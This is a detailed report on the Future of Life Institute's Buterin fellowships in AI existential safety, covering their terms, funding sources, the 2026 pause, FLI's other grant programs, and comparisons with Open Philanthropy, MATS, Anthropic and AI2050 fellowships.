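# The Future of Life Institute's Buterin fellowships, its other grants, and comparable AI safety fellowships

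## What the Buterin fellowships offer and who pays for them

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a US nonprofit that campaigns and funds work on extreme risks from technology, mainly AI. It was founded in 2014, and its president is the physicist Max Tegmark.

Since 2021 FLI has offered the Vitalik Buterin Fellowships in AI Existential Safety. They pay PhD students and postdoctoral researchers to study how AI could cause human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster, and how to prevent it. The fellowships are named after Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, because his money started them. Each fellowship supports a named person for several years, whereas a project grant pays a team or an organization for a specified piece of work.

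### What a fellow receives

The PhD fellowships cover tuition and fees for five years, with a possible extension, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Technical PhD Fellowships* page. Fellows also get a stipend of $40,000 a year at universities in the US, the UK and Canada, and a $10,000 fund for research costs such as travel and computing. Postdocs get $80,000 a year in the same three countries and a $10,000 fund for the same purposes, according to the institute's *Technical Postdoctoral Fellowships* page. Both groups are invited to events where they can meet other researchers in the field.

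Elsewhere, FLI adjusts the stipend to local conditions. The dollar amounts have not changed since the first call in 2021, so inflation has reduced their value. In its calls for applications, FLI offered to cover the stipend of a PhD student's own program "up to $40,000", which reads as a maximum, but its web page lists the stipend as $40,000.

The $10,000 fund appears to be annual for PhD fellows, though the evidence is weaker for postdocs. FLI's two fellowship pages give the sum but not how often it is paid. In the last PhD call, reproduced in Oregon State University's *AI Existential Safety PhD Fellowship 2026*, "annual funding" covers tuition, fees and the stipend, "as well as a fund of $10,000". Read literally, this makes the fund part of the annual funding. The Future of Life Institute's *2022 Annual Report* (2023) supports this reading, since it promises a stipend and research fund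 throughout the fellows' studies. The postdoc calls describe the stipend as "annual" but don't apply the word to the fund.

The fund is probably yearly for PhD students, and for postdocs it could be yearly or one-time. Over five years, a PhD student would receive $210,000 if the fund is paid once or $250,000 if it is paid yearly, not counting tuition. A postdoc who stays the full three years would receive $250,000 or $270,000.

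### How the application works

The PhD award is open to people of any nationality who are about to start a doctorate or are current PhD students without other funding for this kind of work. Its deadline in the last round was November 21, 2025, and earlier rounds closed between late October and mid-November.

New students apply to FLI and to universities in the same season. FLI draws up a shortlist and refunds shortlisted applicants their application fees for up to five PhD programs. In earlier rounds it also invited them to an information session about research groups suited to the work, as Chen and Jin, two fellows from the first class, explained in their notice for the second. Students whom FLI chooses must still be admitted to a university in the ordinary way.

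Postdocs apply a little later (the last deadline was January 5, 2026) and need to find a host first. According to *Future of Life Institute*, a funding notice from Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, applicants must name a mentor at the host institution, typically a professor, who commits in writing to support their AI existential safety research if they receive the award. The host can be anywhere in the world.

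FLI also commits more firmly to the PhD award than to the postdoctoral one. In the 2023 call, which the forum user mmfli posted for FLI as *AI Existential Safety Fellowships*, the PhD award runs for five years, and the call mentions no yearly review. The postdoctoral award runs for three years, and FLI renews it each year only if the progress report is satisfactory. ResearchConnect's *Applications Open for 2026 Vitalik Buterin PhD and Postdoctoral Fellowships* gives the same terms for the last round.

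Anyone who accepts either award must also sign a pledge to donate half their pay if they join certain AI companies within two years of finishing.

### What counts as AI existential safety research

FLI's definition covers two kinds of work. The first is research into the most probable ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe, and into what kinds of research would make one less likely. An existential catastrophe is one that "permanently and drastically curtails humanity's potential", most obviously extinction. The second kind is technical work that could, if it succeeded, help reduce the risk from very powerful AI to extremely low levels.

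The Future of Life Institute lists interpretability research, which studies what is going on inside a trained model, as an example of work that qualifies. It qualifies to the extent that it helps someone analyze whether the system might behave catastrophically in situations unlike those it has encountered so far. A project that only explains why an image classifier confuses huskies with wolves would presumably have difficulty meeting that condition.

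Research that makes AI safer or fairer does not automatically qualify for the fellowship. FLI's examples include preventing self-driving cars from colliding and keeping software that predicts reoffending from discriminating by race. FLI calls such work valuable but outside the fellowship's scope. Research that only makes AI systems more competent, such as work on better generative models, is also outside the scope.

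Any of these projects can still qualify if it is part of a coherent plan for generalizing the results and using them to reduce existential risk. The applicant's argument for how the work would reduce that risk therefore matters more than the topic. This seems sensible, since nobody knows which technical topics will turn out to matter, but it leaves a lot to the reviewers' judgment.

The results FLI displays suggest that it interprets the fellowships' focus on extinction risk fairly loosely. They include papers from the Jinesis AI Lab on political bias in language models and on how content moderation differs between countries, neither of which has an obvious connection to human extinction. Several of the lab's papers are by Zhijing Jin, a 2022 fellow. Jin is now an assistant professor at the University of Toronto, so the fellowship may not have paid for the papers FLI displays.

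### How many fellows there are

As of October 2026 FLI listed 17 PhD fellows and 4 postdocs.

| Class | PhD fellows | Postdocs |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 8 | 1 |
| 2023 | 2 | 1 |
| 2024 | 2 | 2 |
| 2025 | 2 | 0 |
| 2026 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 17 | 4 |

The 2026 class consists of Joie Zhang at the University of Washington and Lisa Thiergart and Yawen Duan at Oxford. But in August 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *Technical PhD Fellowships* page showed only 15 PhD fellows and no 2026 class, and it listed Duan in the class of 2023 at Cambridge. FLI has since moved Duan's entry without explaining why. Whichever class Duan belongs to, the 2026 round added two new fellows, and the 2023 class had three people when FLI first listed it.

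The first class had eight PhD students, and each class since has had two or three. Six of the 17 students are at UC Berkeley. FLI lists no postdocs for 2025 or 2026, although it took postdoctoral applications for both years. It was late to list the 2026 PhD class, so it could still add a postdoc from the last round.

FLI also runs a fellowship, separate from the Buterin fellowships, for PhD students who work on AI governance between the US and China. FLI's *US-China AI Governance PhD Fellowships* page lists the same funding and five fellows, three from 2025 and two from 2026. These fellows do not belong in the count above.

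If all 21 Buterin fellows drew the full US rate for the full term, stipends and research funds would cost roughly $4.6 million to $5.3 million, depending on whether the $10,000 is yearly. Tuition is extra and could add a good deal, especially at private US universities. But some fellows will have joined partway through a PhD or finished early, which would lower the total.

### Where the money comes from

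In 2021 Buterin gave FLI a very large holding of the cryptocurrency Shiba Inu (SHIB). InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute* values the gift at $665.8 million. That is a nominal figure, and FLI was unlikely to be able to sell so many tokens at the quoted price. Buterin says FLI raised about $500 million by selling them.

The tax filings fit his account reasonably well. ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute* page, which collects them, shows $670.5 million in contributions for 2021 and a $123.6 million loss on asset sales that year. FLI's net assets rose from $2.4 million at the end of 2020 to $537.1 million at the end of 2021, so virtually everything it owned at that point came from Buterin's gift.

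The gift came without conditions. FLI says on its current *Finances* page that Buterin has no formal or informal role in its decisions, and his public criticism of FLI in 2026 is at least consistent with that.

The fellowships began as part of a $25 million multi-year grant program that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) announced in June 2021, with thanks to Buterin and "the Shiba Inu community". Shiba Inu Grants would support projects, and Buterin Fellowships would support people, with tentative plans ranging from high school summer programs to postdocs. FLI now lists only PhD and postdoctoral fellowships. The program covered nuclear war and engineered pandemics as well as AI, and its $25 million was less than a twentieth of what FLI held at the end of 2021.

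FLI's most recent audit, its *Financial Statements* for 2025, shows $45,197,838 from the Lightcone Foundation, more than 99% of the year's revenue. This money almost certainly came from FLI's earlier major donor through the foundation. (The Lightcone Foundation is separate from Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs the web forum LessWrong.)

In 2022, FLI lost $150.8 million on its investments and gave $372.7 million to charitable organizations, according to its *Statements of Financial Position*, and its net assets fell to $11.6 million. The largest grant in Kindora's *Future of Life Institute* profile, which copies grant lists from tax filings, is $162,587,667 "to establish the Lightcone Foundation, a related organization to FLI". Kindora wrongly dates this grant to 2025. The foundation's first tax return, which Siviq reproduces, is for 2022 and reports exactly the same sum,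 all of it from related organizations. FLI received only $21,898 in new contributions in 2022, so the $162.6 million must have come from assets it already held.

Since then, the Lightcone Foundation has given money back to FLI. Kindora's *Lightcone Foundation* profile lists grants to FLI of $4.25 million and $21.05 million, again with unreliable dates, but the amounts match FLI's accounts for 2023 and 2024. Subtracting $4.25 million from FLI's total contributions for 2023 leaves exactly $624,714, which is the income FLI claimed for that year according to InfluenceWatch. Subtracting $21.05 million from the 2024 total leaves about $87,000, close to the $85,000 that an older version of the Future of Life Institute's *Finances* page listed as 2024 income from individual and new donors. In 2025, donors other than Lightcone gave FLI less than $37,000 in total.

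This doesn't prove that all the money Lightcone paid out in 2025 came from SHIB tokens, since some of what it pays out is investment return and it may have found other donors since 2022. But it finished its first year with $147.7 million, about twice the $70.5 million it then gave FLI over three years. All four members of its 2022 board (Tegmark, FLI's executive director Anthony Aguirre, Meia Chita-Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn) also sat on FLI's board. FLI says that "funds functioning as an endowment" covered its spending in 2025, but it finished that year with only $4.3 million in net assets of its own, so most of the endowment must be held elsewhere, most likely at Lightcone.

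FLI describes the Beneficial AI Foundation as its partner in running the fellowships. The 2025 call mentioned the foundation, but the 2023 call did not. FLI has not published how the two divide the work or the cost. FLI's 2025 accounts list the foundation as a related organization that owed FLI $163,034 for payroll and other costs FLI had paid on its behalf. Lightcone has also given the foundation about $1.9 million in two grants, so even if the foundation pays part of the fellowships' cost, at least some of that money probably came from Buterin as well.

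The fellowships do not depend on finding a new donor each year because they draw on a large pool of money. That pool is finite and controlled by a few people, and money spent on the fellowships is no longer available for other uses.

### The pause

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) took no applications in the fall of 2026 for any of its fellowships, including the PhD and postdoctoral awards and the US-China program. On its *Fellowships* page, FLI says it is pausing to "reflect on the program and reassess its direction for the future" and has no timeline to share.

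In the same notice, FLI praises the fellows' research and what they have done since, and gives no reason for the pause other than the reassessment. It does not mention ending funding for current fellows, some of whom have most of a five-year award left.

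## How the fellowships fit among FLI's other grants

FLI made grants for six years before it offered a fellowship, and most of its grant money still goes to other grants. It doesn't take unsolicited requests. According to FLI's *Grantmaking work* page, the main way for an outsider to get money, apart from the fellowships, is to answer a request for proposals (RFP), a public call for applications on a theme FLI has set. FLI also makes grants to institutions outside these calls.

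### The 2015 round

In January 2015 Elon Musk pledged $10 million to FLI for research on keeping AI beneficial, and FLI invited proposals for about $6 million of it. About 300 applicants asked for a total of $105 million. FLI chose 37 and awarded $7.1 million, according to its *2015 Annual Report* (2016). That is an acceptance rate of about 12% and a mean award of about $190,000.

The extra million came from Open Philanthropy, a US funder now called Coefficient Giving. It contributed $1,186,000 because it thought $6 million would leave good proposals unfunded. Its money also got around the requirement that Musk's donation be paid out evenly over three years, which made it nearly impossible to spend the whole budget if any winning projects were shorter.

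The awards varied a lot in size. The 37 amounts FLI published add up to $6.7 million, of which $1.5 million went to one Oxford-Cambridge AI policy research center led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Four conference and education grants came to about $450,000. The other 32 were project grants of $20,000 to $342,727, with a median of about $130,000.

FLI had planned this split between projects and centers. Its original call, reproduced on the *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* page, offered project grants of $100,000 to $500,000 to small groups of collaborators for up to three years of research on one problem. A center grant paid $500,000 to $2 million to set up a research center on AI policy, which could pass some of the money on to others.

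Applicants for project grants first submitted a summary of 300 to 500 words, a rough budget and a CV. A panel screened these and invited the better applicants to write a full proposal of up to 15 pages. Outside experts reviewed the full proposals in confidence, and a panel of scientists then ranked them by expected positive impact per dollar. FLI used 16 reviewers.

FLI's overview of its programs now shows 34 grants for 2015, but the page for that round still shows 37 researchers and a total of $6.5 million. FLI doesn't explain the difference. The 37 awards were recommendations to a donor-advised fund (an account at another charity, which makes the payments), and FLI paid for multi-year projects one year at a time. A few awards could have fallen through, merged or ended early, but that is a guess.

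### What went right and wrong in 2015

Open Philanthropy followed the round closely, so there is better evidence about these grants than about anything FLI has funded since. The evidence isn't neutral, because Open Philanthropy was assessing a round it had paid for, and Daniel Dewey, who helped FLI run the round, had joined Open Philanthropy's staff by the time of the follow-up.

One problem was the pressure to keep budgets small. FLI told finalists that proposals under $100,000 were more likely to succeed, although its call had set roughly that amount as the minimum. Ten of the 32 project grants were for less. Open Philanthropy suspected that this pressure had helped drive away some strong proposals from leading institutions, and that this was part of the reason deep learning was somewhat underrepresented among the winners. In hindsight that gap was unfortunate, since all of today's leading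 AI systems are built on deep learning.

A year and a half into the projects, Open Philanthropy had grown more worried about relabeling, in which researchers apply the term "AI safety" to work they would have done anyway. A fellowship seems less prone to this because a new PhD student has no earlier research program to continue, although the student's adviser does.

Dewey judged that four of the 37 projects were particularly likely to help the field grow. Nine others seemed good enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them directly, and unlikely to have happened without the round. Eight grants went to people or groups in the effective altruism community who would probably have done something similar anyway. Dewey had low confidence in these judgments because he hadn't studied the projects in depth. If the judgments are roughly right, about a third of the awards clearly funded something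 new and useful.

About eight of the winning proposals were below the cutoff when Open Philanthropy decided to add its money. Judging by their first-year reports, six of these projects seemed to be going fairly well and two were behind, so FLI could probably have spent more in 2015 without a large drop in quality. However, Open Philanthropy had found significantly fewer very strong first-round proposals than it had expected from FLI's figures.

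Individual reviewers had a lot of influence. Dario Amodei, now the chief executive of Anthropic, was then advising Open Philanthropy and sat on the review panel. He argued for 11 proposals to advance to the second round, of which ten did and four won grants. The field was also small enough that funders and applicants often knew each other. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), the original version of Open Philanthropy's write-up, discloses that one applicant was both a friend of several staff members and a paid adviser, and that the director of another group of applicants shared a house with two GiveWell analysts.

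Many of the projects ran for three years on about $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy said it would expect one graduate student to cost. A Buterin PhD fellow gets $40,000 to $50,000 a year plus tuition, so the typical 2015 project was about the size of a PhD fellowship, except that a senior researcher controlled the money. AI Impacts, which studies when human-level AI might arrive, received a smaller grant of $49,310. In *New funding for AI Impacts*, Grace (2015) expected this and $8,700 from another funder to pay for one part-time researcher until September 2016, with a little left over for workshops and the website.

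### The 2018 round

When FLI announced the first winners, it planned to spend the remaining $4 million of Musk's pledge on whichever areas proved most promising (Kumar, 2015, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*). Three years later it chose artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can. This round was much harder to get into. 181 teams asked for $47 million and ten of them shared $2 million, an acceptance rate of 5.5% (Future of Life Institute, 2019, *2018 Annual Report*).

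The mean award was $200,000, almost the same as before. Allan Dafoe, then at Yale, received $276,000 for a program on how governments and companies could govern advanced AI. Owain Evans at Oxford received $225,000 to study whether people can solve hard problems by breaking them into many small, mostly independent tasks. According to the abstract on the Future of Life Institute's *2018 AGI Safety Grant Program* page, the people stood in for AI systems that might one day help humans supervise a more capable AI by dividing the work in the same way.

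Evans had also won a grant in 2015, as had Stefano Ermon of Stanford. Only two of the ten winners were repeats, which suggests that the open call was still finding new people. But FLI turned down 171 teams, and a call this selective takes more of the applicants' time than the funder's.

### What FLI has funded since 2021

After Buterin's gift, FLI's calls for proposals moved away from technical AI research. In 2022 it opened a $3 million program on the humanitarian impacts of nuclear war, which led to ten grants. A later program on how to stop AI from concentrating power in a few hands led to 13.

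In 2024 FLI made much smaller awards of $15,000 each to 16 of 130 applicants from 39 countries, for a total of $240,000 (Future of Life Institute, 2024). Ten winners were studying how AI affects the UN's development goals on poverty, health, energy or climate. One of them, Nicholas Ngepah of the African Institute for Inclusive Growth in South Africa, was looking at AI's role in reducing maternal mortality. The other six designed institutions to govern AGI. Haydn Belfield at Cambridge, for example, proposed an international laboratory modeled on the physics center CERN.

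With the money it spent on all 16 grants, FLI could have supported about one Buterin PhD fellow for five years, not counting tuition. Small grants are a good way to get many ideas from many countries, but $15,000 is too little for anyone to work on a problem for long. It pays for a paper, mostly from people who already have a salary.

FLI extended its fellowships to policy in September 2024, when it launched the US-China AI Governance PhD Fellowships. The five fellows would cost $1.05 million to $1.25 million over five years, before tuition. The case for funding individuals seems at least as good here, because few people understand both AI policy and the two countries, and training someone to do so takes years. The risk is that relations between the two governments change before a student finishes a dissertation.

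FLI makes its grants to institutions outside its open calls. It lists 38 from 2021 to 2025, including 16 in 2023, and describes its 2024 and 2025 lists as selections. These grants are the quickest way to support an existing organization, but they are also the hardest to judge from outside, because there is no published call to compare the recipients against and no acceptance rate.

### The 2025 program for unions, parents and religious groups

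FLI's most detailed recent call offered up to $5 million for projects that would educate and organize the public, or particular groups within it, around AI safety. It had nothing to do with research careers. Individual grants were to be $100,000 to $500,000, according to FLI's *Multistakeholder Engagement for Safe and Prosperous AI* page.

Applicants had until February 4, 2025, to send a letter of intent with three 200-word statements on the project, its expected impact and their track record. FLI promised to tell them within three weeks whether to submit a full proposal. Full proposals were due by March 17 and could be up to eight pages, with a detailed budget. Outside experts reviewed them in confidence. Projects could last up to three years, but FLI committed to funding only the first year, and later payments depended on satisfactory progress. As in 2015, the host institution could take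 no more than 15% for overhead.

FLI wanted professional organizers, evidence from earlier campaigns, and measurable goals. Its examples of suitable projects included large protests, provided the organizers had a clear plan and reasons to expect success. It was unlikely to fund anything overly partisan or to give existing organizations general support.

There are 14 recipients. Two projects involve labor unions, one of them in Germany and Greece. Another, "Building Parent Power for AI Safety", studies how children use AI and pushes for new laws and changes in company behavior. One grant supports teaching materials for religious communities, and another explores how Buddhists could engage with AI safety. FLI is also paying for a campaign to prevent superintelligence and normalize an international moratorium on AI scaling.

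FLI doesn't give the amounts, but based on its minimum and maximum, the 14 grants would total between $1.4 million and $5 million, or $100,000 to about $357,000 each on average. The averages for 2015 and 2018 fall within that range, as the table shows, so these grants could have been smaller or larger on average than those in either year.

| Program | Applicants | Awards | Total | Average award |
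|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety, 2015 | about 300 | 37 | $7.1 million | $190,000 |
| AGI safety, 2018 | 181 | 10 | $2 million | $200,000 |
| Nuclear war, 2022 | – | 10 | $3 million planned | $300,000 if all spent |
| Small grants, 2024 | 130 | 16 | $240,000 | $15,000 |
| Multistakeholder, 2025 | – | 14 | $1.4 million to $5 million | $100,000 to $357,000 |

A clumsy organizing campaign can turn a union or a political party against the cause, whereas a weak PhD just produces some papers nobody reads. But organizing can produce results much sooner. A PhD student who started in 2025 may not finish until 2030, so someone who expects very powerful AI before then could reasonably prefer to spend the money on the unions.

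### The fellowships' share of the money

At full US rates, the 17 PhD awards would cost $3.6 million to $4.3 million over five years, excluding tuition, depending on whether the $10,000 research fund is paid once or every year. FLI now spends several times that on grants in one year. The table combines figures from FLI's *Audited Financial Statements* for 2023 and 2024 with figures from its 2025 audit.

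| Year | Grants to charitable organizations | Other programs | Of which marketing and communications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $9.2 million | $6.1 million | $1.0 million |
| 2024 | $7.3 million | $8.6 million | $1.9 million |
| 2025 | $26.7 million | $17.6 million | $5.8 million |

In 2024, FLI would have been paying 12 PhD students and 4 postdocs, at a total cost of $0.8 million to $1 million, if every fellow selected by then was drawing the full rate. Two more students would have raised the total to about $0.9 million to $1.1 million in 2025. The fellowships would have been equivalent to 11% to 13% of FLI's grants in 2024 but only 3% to 4% in 2025, because the other grants grew so much. Tuition would raise both percentages, though the 2025 figure would probably stay well under 10%.

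These percentages are rough, partly because the grant totals include more than gifts to outsiders. The most extreme case is the 2022 total, which includes the $162.6 million that set up the Lightcone Foundation. The 2025 audit doesn't list recipients. Aguirre, FLI's executive director, sat on the boards of seven other nonprofits, including Future of Life Europe and the Windfall Trust, and any grants to them would count toward the $26.7 million. The multistakeholder program accounts for at most $5 million of that. If much of the rest went to sister organizations, the fellowships made up a larger share of FLI's grants to everyone else.

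The grant line may not include all the fellowships, either. FLI has a separate line for "contracts and awards", which came to $2 million in 2025, and it doesn't publish which of the two lines covers the fellowships.

According to its audit, the Future of Life Institute records an unconditional grant in full when it promises the money, and a conditional grant only once the recipient has largely met the conditions. At the end of 2025 it owed just $43,000 in grants, none of it long-term. So the remaining years of the fellows' awards weren't recorded as debts, even though some fellows had four years left. The most likely reason is that FLI treats each year as conditional on the student's progress, though it's possible that another organization is paying. Neither would mean that FLI intends to stop funding the fellows.

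### Buterin's complaint about politics

In March 2026 Buterin publicly distanced himself from FLI's new direction. According to his post, quoted in Bitcoinist's *Vitalik Buterin's SHIB Gift Backfires*, FLI had originally shown him a plan covering all the major existential risks ("bio, nuclear, AI…"), along with work on peace and on helping people find out the truth. He thought it had since turned to large-scale political and cultural advocacy about AI. He had also expected FLI to get only $10 million to $25 million for the tokens, a small fraction of what it raised.

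FLI was doing political work long before it met Buterin. In 2018 it worked with a state assemblyman to get California's legislature to endorse its AI principles, campaigned at the UN for a ban on autonomous weapons, and promoted a film about killer drones that it thought had been seen 70 million times. These campaigns cost little compared with research, which made up 89% of FLI's spending in 2015 and 75% in 2018.

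The record since then mostly supports Buterin. None of the eight institutional grants on the Future of Life Institute's *2025 Grants* page is for a technical research project. The closest is general support for CARMA, a group that does research on the risks of advanced AI and advocates for its findings. Others paid for online videos, a media investigation of big technology companies, a faith-based initiative in Utah and a "Pro-Family, Pro-Human AI" project. With the 14 multistakeholder grants, there were 22 awards, nearly all for advocacy, public education or policy. The institute's marketing and communications costs also grew sixfold in two years, and in 2025 were at least five times what the fellows would have received in stipends and research funds.

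The complaint applies less well to the 2024 grants. According to its *2024 Grants* page, FLI supported the economist Anton Korinek's research on transformative AI and a Federation of American Scientists project on how AI affects nuclear weapons, biotechnology and cybersecurity. It also joined another funder's round on building safeguards into computer hardware. These grants still cover a fairly broad range of topics, although all of them center on AI. FLI had also fulfilled its commitment on nuclear war through the 2022 program.

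Counting grants is a crude measure because the amounts are missing and most of the $26.7 million can't be traced to a named recipient, so a few large research grants could change the conclusion. But the Buterin fellowships are FLI's only open calls since 2018 devoted to technical AI safety research, and FLI has paused them.

In its 2025 call, FLI argued that many lawmakers understand the risks of AI but don't feel enough public pressure to act, especially when technology companies are lobbying them. If that is right, funding another organizer may well do more good than funding another PhD student. FLI was free to make the change because Buterin's gift came without conditions. A donor who wants to pay for technical research should probably attach conditions to the gift.

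## Scale, selectivity and aims compared with other fellowships

From 2018 to 2022, Open Philanthropy ran a PhD fellowship so similar to FLI's that some students held both. The other large fellowships in the field either last a few months or go to researchers who already have careers.

### The Open Philanthropy AI Fellowship

Open Philanthropy chose 40 fellows in five classes and budgeted about $8.7 million for them. The totals below come from its list of the five grants, *Open Phil AI Fellowship*, and the applicant numbers come from its pages on each class.

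| Class | Fellows | Applicants | Acceptance rate | Total | Cost per fellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 7 | over 180 | about 3.9% | $1,245,000 | $178,000 |
| 2019 | 8 | over 175 | about 4.6% | $2,325,000 | $291,000 |
| 2020 | 10 | over 380 | about 2.6% | $2,300,000 | $230,000 |
| 2021 | 4 | 397 | 1.0% | $1,000,000 | $250,000 |
| 2022 | 11 | – | – | $1,840,000 | $167,000 |
| Total | 40 | – | – | $8,710,000 | $218,000 |

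Two of these classes also appear elsewhere with different figures. Good Ventures, the foundation behind most of Open Philanthropy's grants, reports five fellows and $1.3 million for 2021 in *Open Phil AI Fellowship*. Open Philanthropy reports four fellows and $1 million but still lists five names, and says it may update the total as costs become final. Most likely one of the five declined the award or left early, and Open Philanthropy corrected the numbers without removing the name. The $300,000 difference is roughly the cost of one fellow. For 2018, Good Ventures reports $1,135,000, presumably an earlier estimate. Using it would lower the average cost per fellow to $215,000.

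Either average is low for a program that paid tuition, since the stipend and research money alone would come to $250,000 over five years. The likely reason is that many fellows were funded for less than five years. The 2020 call, reproduced in UCSB GradPost's *The Open Phil AI Fellowship Now Accepting Applications* (2020), offered funding from the year of selection to the end of the fifth year of the PhD, so a student chosen in the third year would get about three years of money. Adam Gleave of UC Berkeley was already a fifth-year student when Open Philanthropy chose the 2022 class. If a year cost $50,000 to $80,000, depending on tuition, $8.7 million would pay for about 110 to 170 years of PhD study, or roughly three to four years per fellow.

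The 2022 average is low for another reason. Five of that year's eleven fellows also won Buterin fellowships, and Open Philanthropy split their cost equally with FLI. If the $1.84 million includes only Open Philanthropy's half of the cost for those five, the full cost was about $216,000 per fellow, similar to other years. Open Philanthropy calls the five Buterin "Postdoctoral" Fellows, evidently by mistake, since all of them were doing or about to start PhDs.

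The five shared students were most of FLI's first and largest PhD class, which had eight. At full rates, splitting their funding would have saved FLI $525,000 to $625,000, so the estimate of $4.6 million to $5.3 million for all 21 Buterin fellows is too high by about that much. Because Open Philanthropy was also willing to fund these five, FLI's money probably didn't decide whether they could study AI safety, though it may have let Open Philanthropy support more students in 2022.

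### Similar terms, different bets

Both programs paid a $40,000 stipend, tuition and fees, and $10,000 for research costs. Open Philanthropy clearly paid the $10,000 every year. This makes it a little more likely that FLI does too, because two funders splitting a student's costs would presumably have agreed on what the student would get.

The eligibility rules differed more. Open Philanthropy's 2020 call was open to students in any country working on any topic in AI. *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (Bergal, 2021), the notice for the final class, asked for applicants interested in making AI's long-term, large-scale effects a focus of their work, and welcomed students who already had funding. FLI funds only AI existential safety research and accepts current students only if they have no other funding for it.

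Open Philanthropy gave its fellows a broad mandate to decide which research was most valuable, so some of them did work that FLI would probably have turned down. According to Open Philanthropy, Aidan Gomez, in the 2019 class, was looking for ways to scale neural networks toward trillions of parameters, and Cody Coleman, in the 2020 class, was trying to make state-of-the-art models cheaper to produce. It says Dan Hendrycks, also in the 2020 class, was building tests of whether models share human values, and Ethan Perez, in the same class, was working on how to train AI to answer questions that people can't. Open Philanthropy also planned to bring fellows together once or twice a year to build a community.

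By 2022 the difference had narrowed. Nearly all of that year's fellows described their research in terms of alignment, robustness or reliability. The main exception was Daniel Kunin at Stanford, who was using tools from physics to explain how neural networks learn.

FLI's funding rule seems better at avoiding waste, because giving a second scholarship to a student who already has a full one mostly saves the other funder money. But the rule only covers existing students. Strong PhD programs in computer science usually fund the students they admit, so many of FLI's incoming fellows would have got a doctorate anyway. The fellowship frees them from relying on an adviser's grants, which often determine what a student works on. That could help a lot with a topic few advisers have money for, and much less at a group like Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, which already works on safety.

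### Why Open Philanthropy stopped

Open Philanthropy's list of grants contains no fellowship class after 2022, and its pages on the fellowship don't explain why. FLI may have made the program redundant, since by 2022 the two funders were choosing many of the same students and offering them the same terms. Cost is an unlikely explanation because the program averaged under $2 million a year.

Another possible explanation is that Open Philanthropy wanted to run fewer small programs itself. When it later closed its funding program for university AI safety groups and handed most of them to an organization called Kairos, it said it was generally interested in moving small grant programs elsewhere. That announcement was about student groups, though, so it is weak evidence about the PhD fellowship.

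Nothing replaced the fellowship directly. Open Philanthropy's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* invites applications from individuals and organizations for full-time or part-time projects, but it has no fixed stipend or annual class. Open Philanthropy has also paid for shorter training. Its website lists a $709,567 grant to extend MATS, the mentoring program described below.

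With FLI's pause, neither program took applications in the fall of 2026. The Cooperative AI Foundation has a PhD fellowship for current and future students who work on cooperative AI, the study of how AI systems can cooperate with each other and with people. Granted AI's *Cooperative AI PhD Fellows Program (2026 Cohort)* lists its last deadline as November 16, 2025. The fellowship's subject is narrower than those of the other two programs, and its cost can't be compared with theirs without figures for its pay and class size.

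### MATS

MATS (now short for Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security) is a nonprofit that places people with experienced AI safety researchers for about three months. It believes that reducing the risks from powerful AI is urgent and that too few researchers work on it. To help fix this shortage, it looks for talent that universities and employers might overlook. Applicants don't need a PhD or a background in AI safety.

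MATS's summer 2026 class was its largest so far, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors, according to its *Summer 2026* page. The mentors came from companies such as Anthropic, nonprofits such as Redwood Research, and the UK government's AI Security Institute. Each fellow works full-time on one project, meets a mentor for at least an hour a week, and usually has a research manager who helps when the project gets stuck. At the end, fellows can apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, which depends on their mentor's endorsement and a blind review of their work. MATS (2026) told prospective applicants that about 75% of fellows stay on.

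MATS began running three programs a year in 2026, and its pay has risen quickly. According to MATS, the autumn 2026 program offered a stipend of $5,000 a month and a computing budget of $8,000 a month. For winter 2027, it raised the stipend to $6,400 a month and the computing budget to as much as $16,000 a month for technical projects. For the whole summer 2027 program, MATS advertises $19,200 plus $24,000 for computing, with free housing, food and travel.

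MATS has published far more about its admissions than any of the other programs. For summer 2026, MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* follows 2,203 applicants through three stages:

- A language model screened out people who clearly fell below a minimum standard, which left 1,991.
- A language model then scored the applications against set criteria. For experimental research, half the score was for research skills, 35% for technical ability and 15% for soft skills. 804 people got through.
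- Applicants chose the mentors they wanted to work with, and the mentors ranked 189 of them. MATS made offers to 126 and put the other 63 on a waiting list.

That is an acceptance rate of 5.7%, or 16% of those who reached the mentors.

### The Anthropic Fellows Program

Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, pays fellows to do four months of full-time research with mentors from its staff. It runs several cohorts a year. In the 2026 call, Anthropic offered a stipend of $3,850 a week, a computing budget of about $15,000 a month, and a desk in Berkeley or London. Fellows do experimental work, mostly with open-source models and public interfaces rather than Anthropic's internal systems, and aim to produce a public result such as a paper.

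The stated aim of Anthropic's fellowship is to support promising technical people whatever their previous experience. But the projects have to fit Anthropic's research priorities, and they are no longer all about safety. *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* (Rumage, 2026) describes a program that spans safety, security and machine learning. A Buterin fellow can spend years on a question that no AI company wants answered, which is probably the best argument for paying for a PhD instead.

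Anthropic's program costs roughly $127,000 per fellow for four months, including about $67,000 for the stipend and $60,000 for computing. *Anthropic Opens AI Safety Fellows Program With $15K Monthly Compute* (Almeida, 2026) puts the total at "likely" over $75,000, which is correct but far below the full amount. Two Anthropic fellows cost about as much for four months as one Buterin PhD fellow does for five years, before tuition.

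Anthropic reports that over 80% of fellows in its previous cohorts produced papers. The version of the call in the University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program* listing attributes that figure to only one of those cohorts, so it may not hold for the larger 2026 program. Even so, the fellowship has led to papers quickly compared with a PhD.

### AI2050

Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, funds researchers who are further along in their careers. Its AI2050 program supports work on problems that must be solved for AI to be hugely beneficial by 2050. The 2026 class has 28 fellows, 6 senior and 22 early-career, according to the European research network ELLIS.

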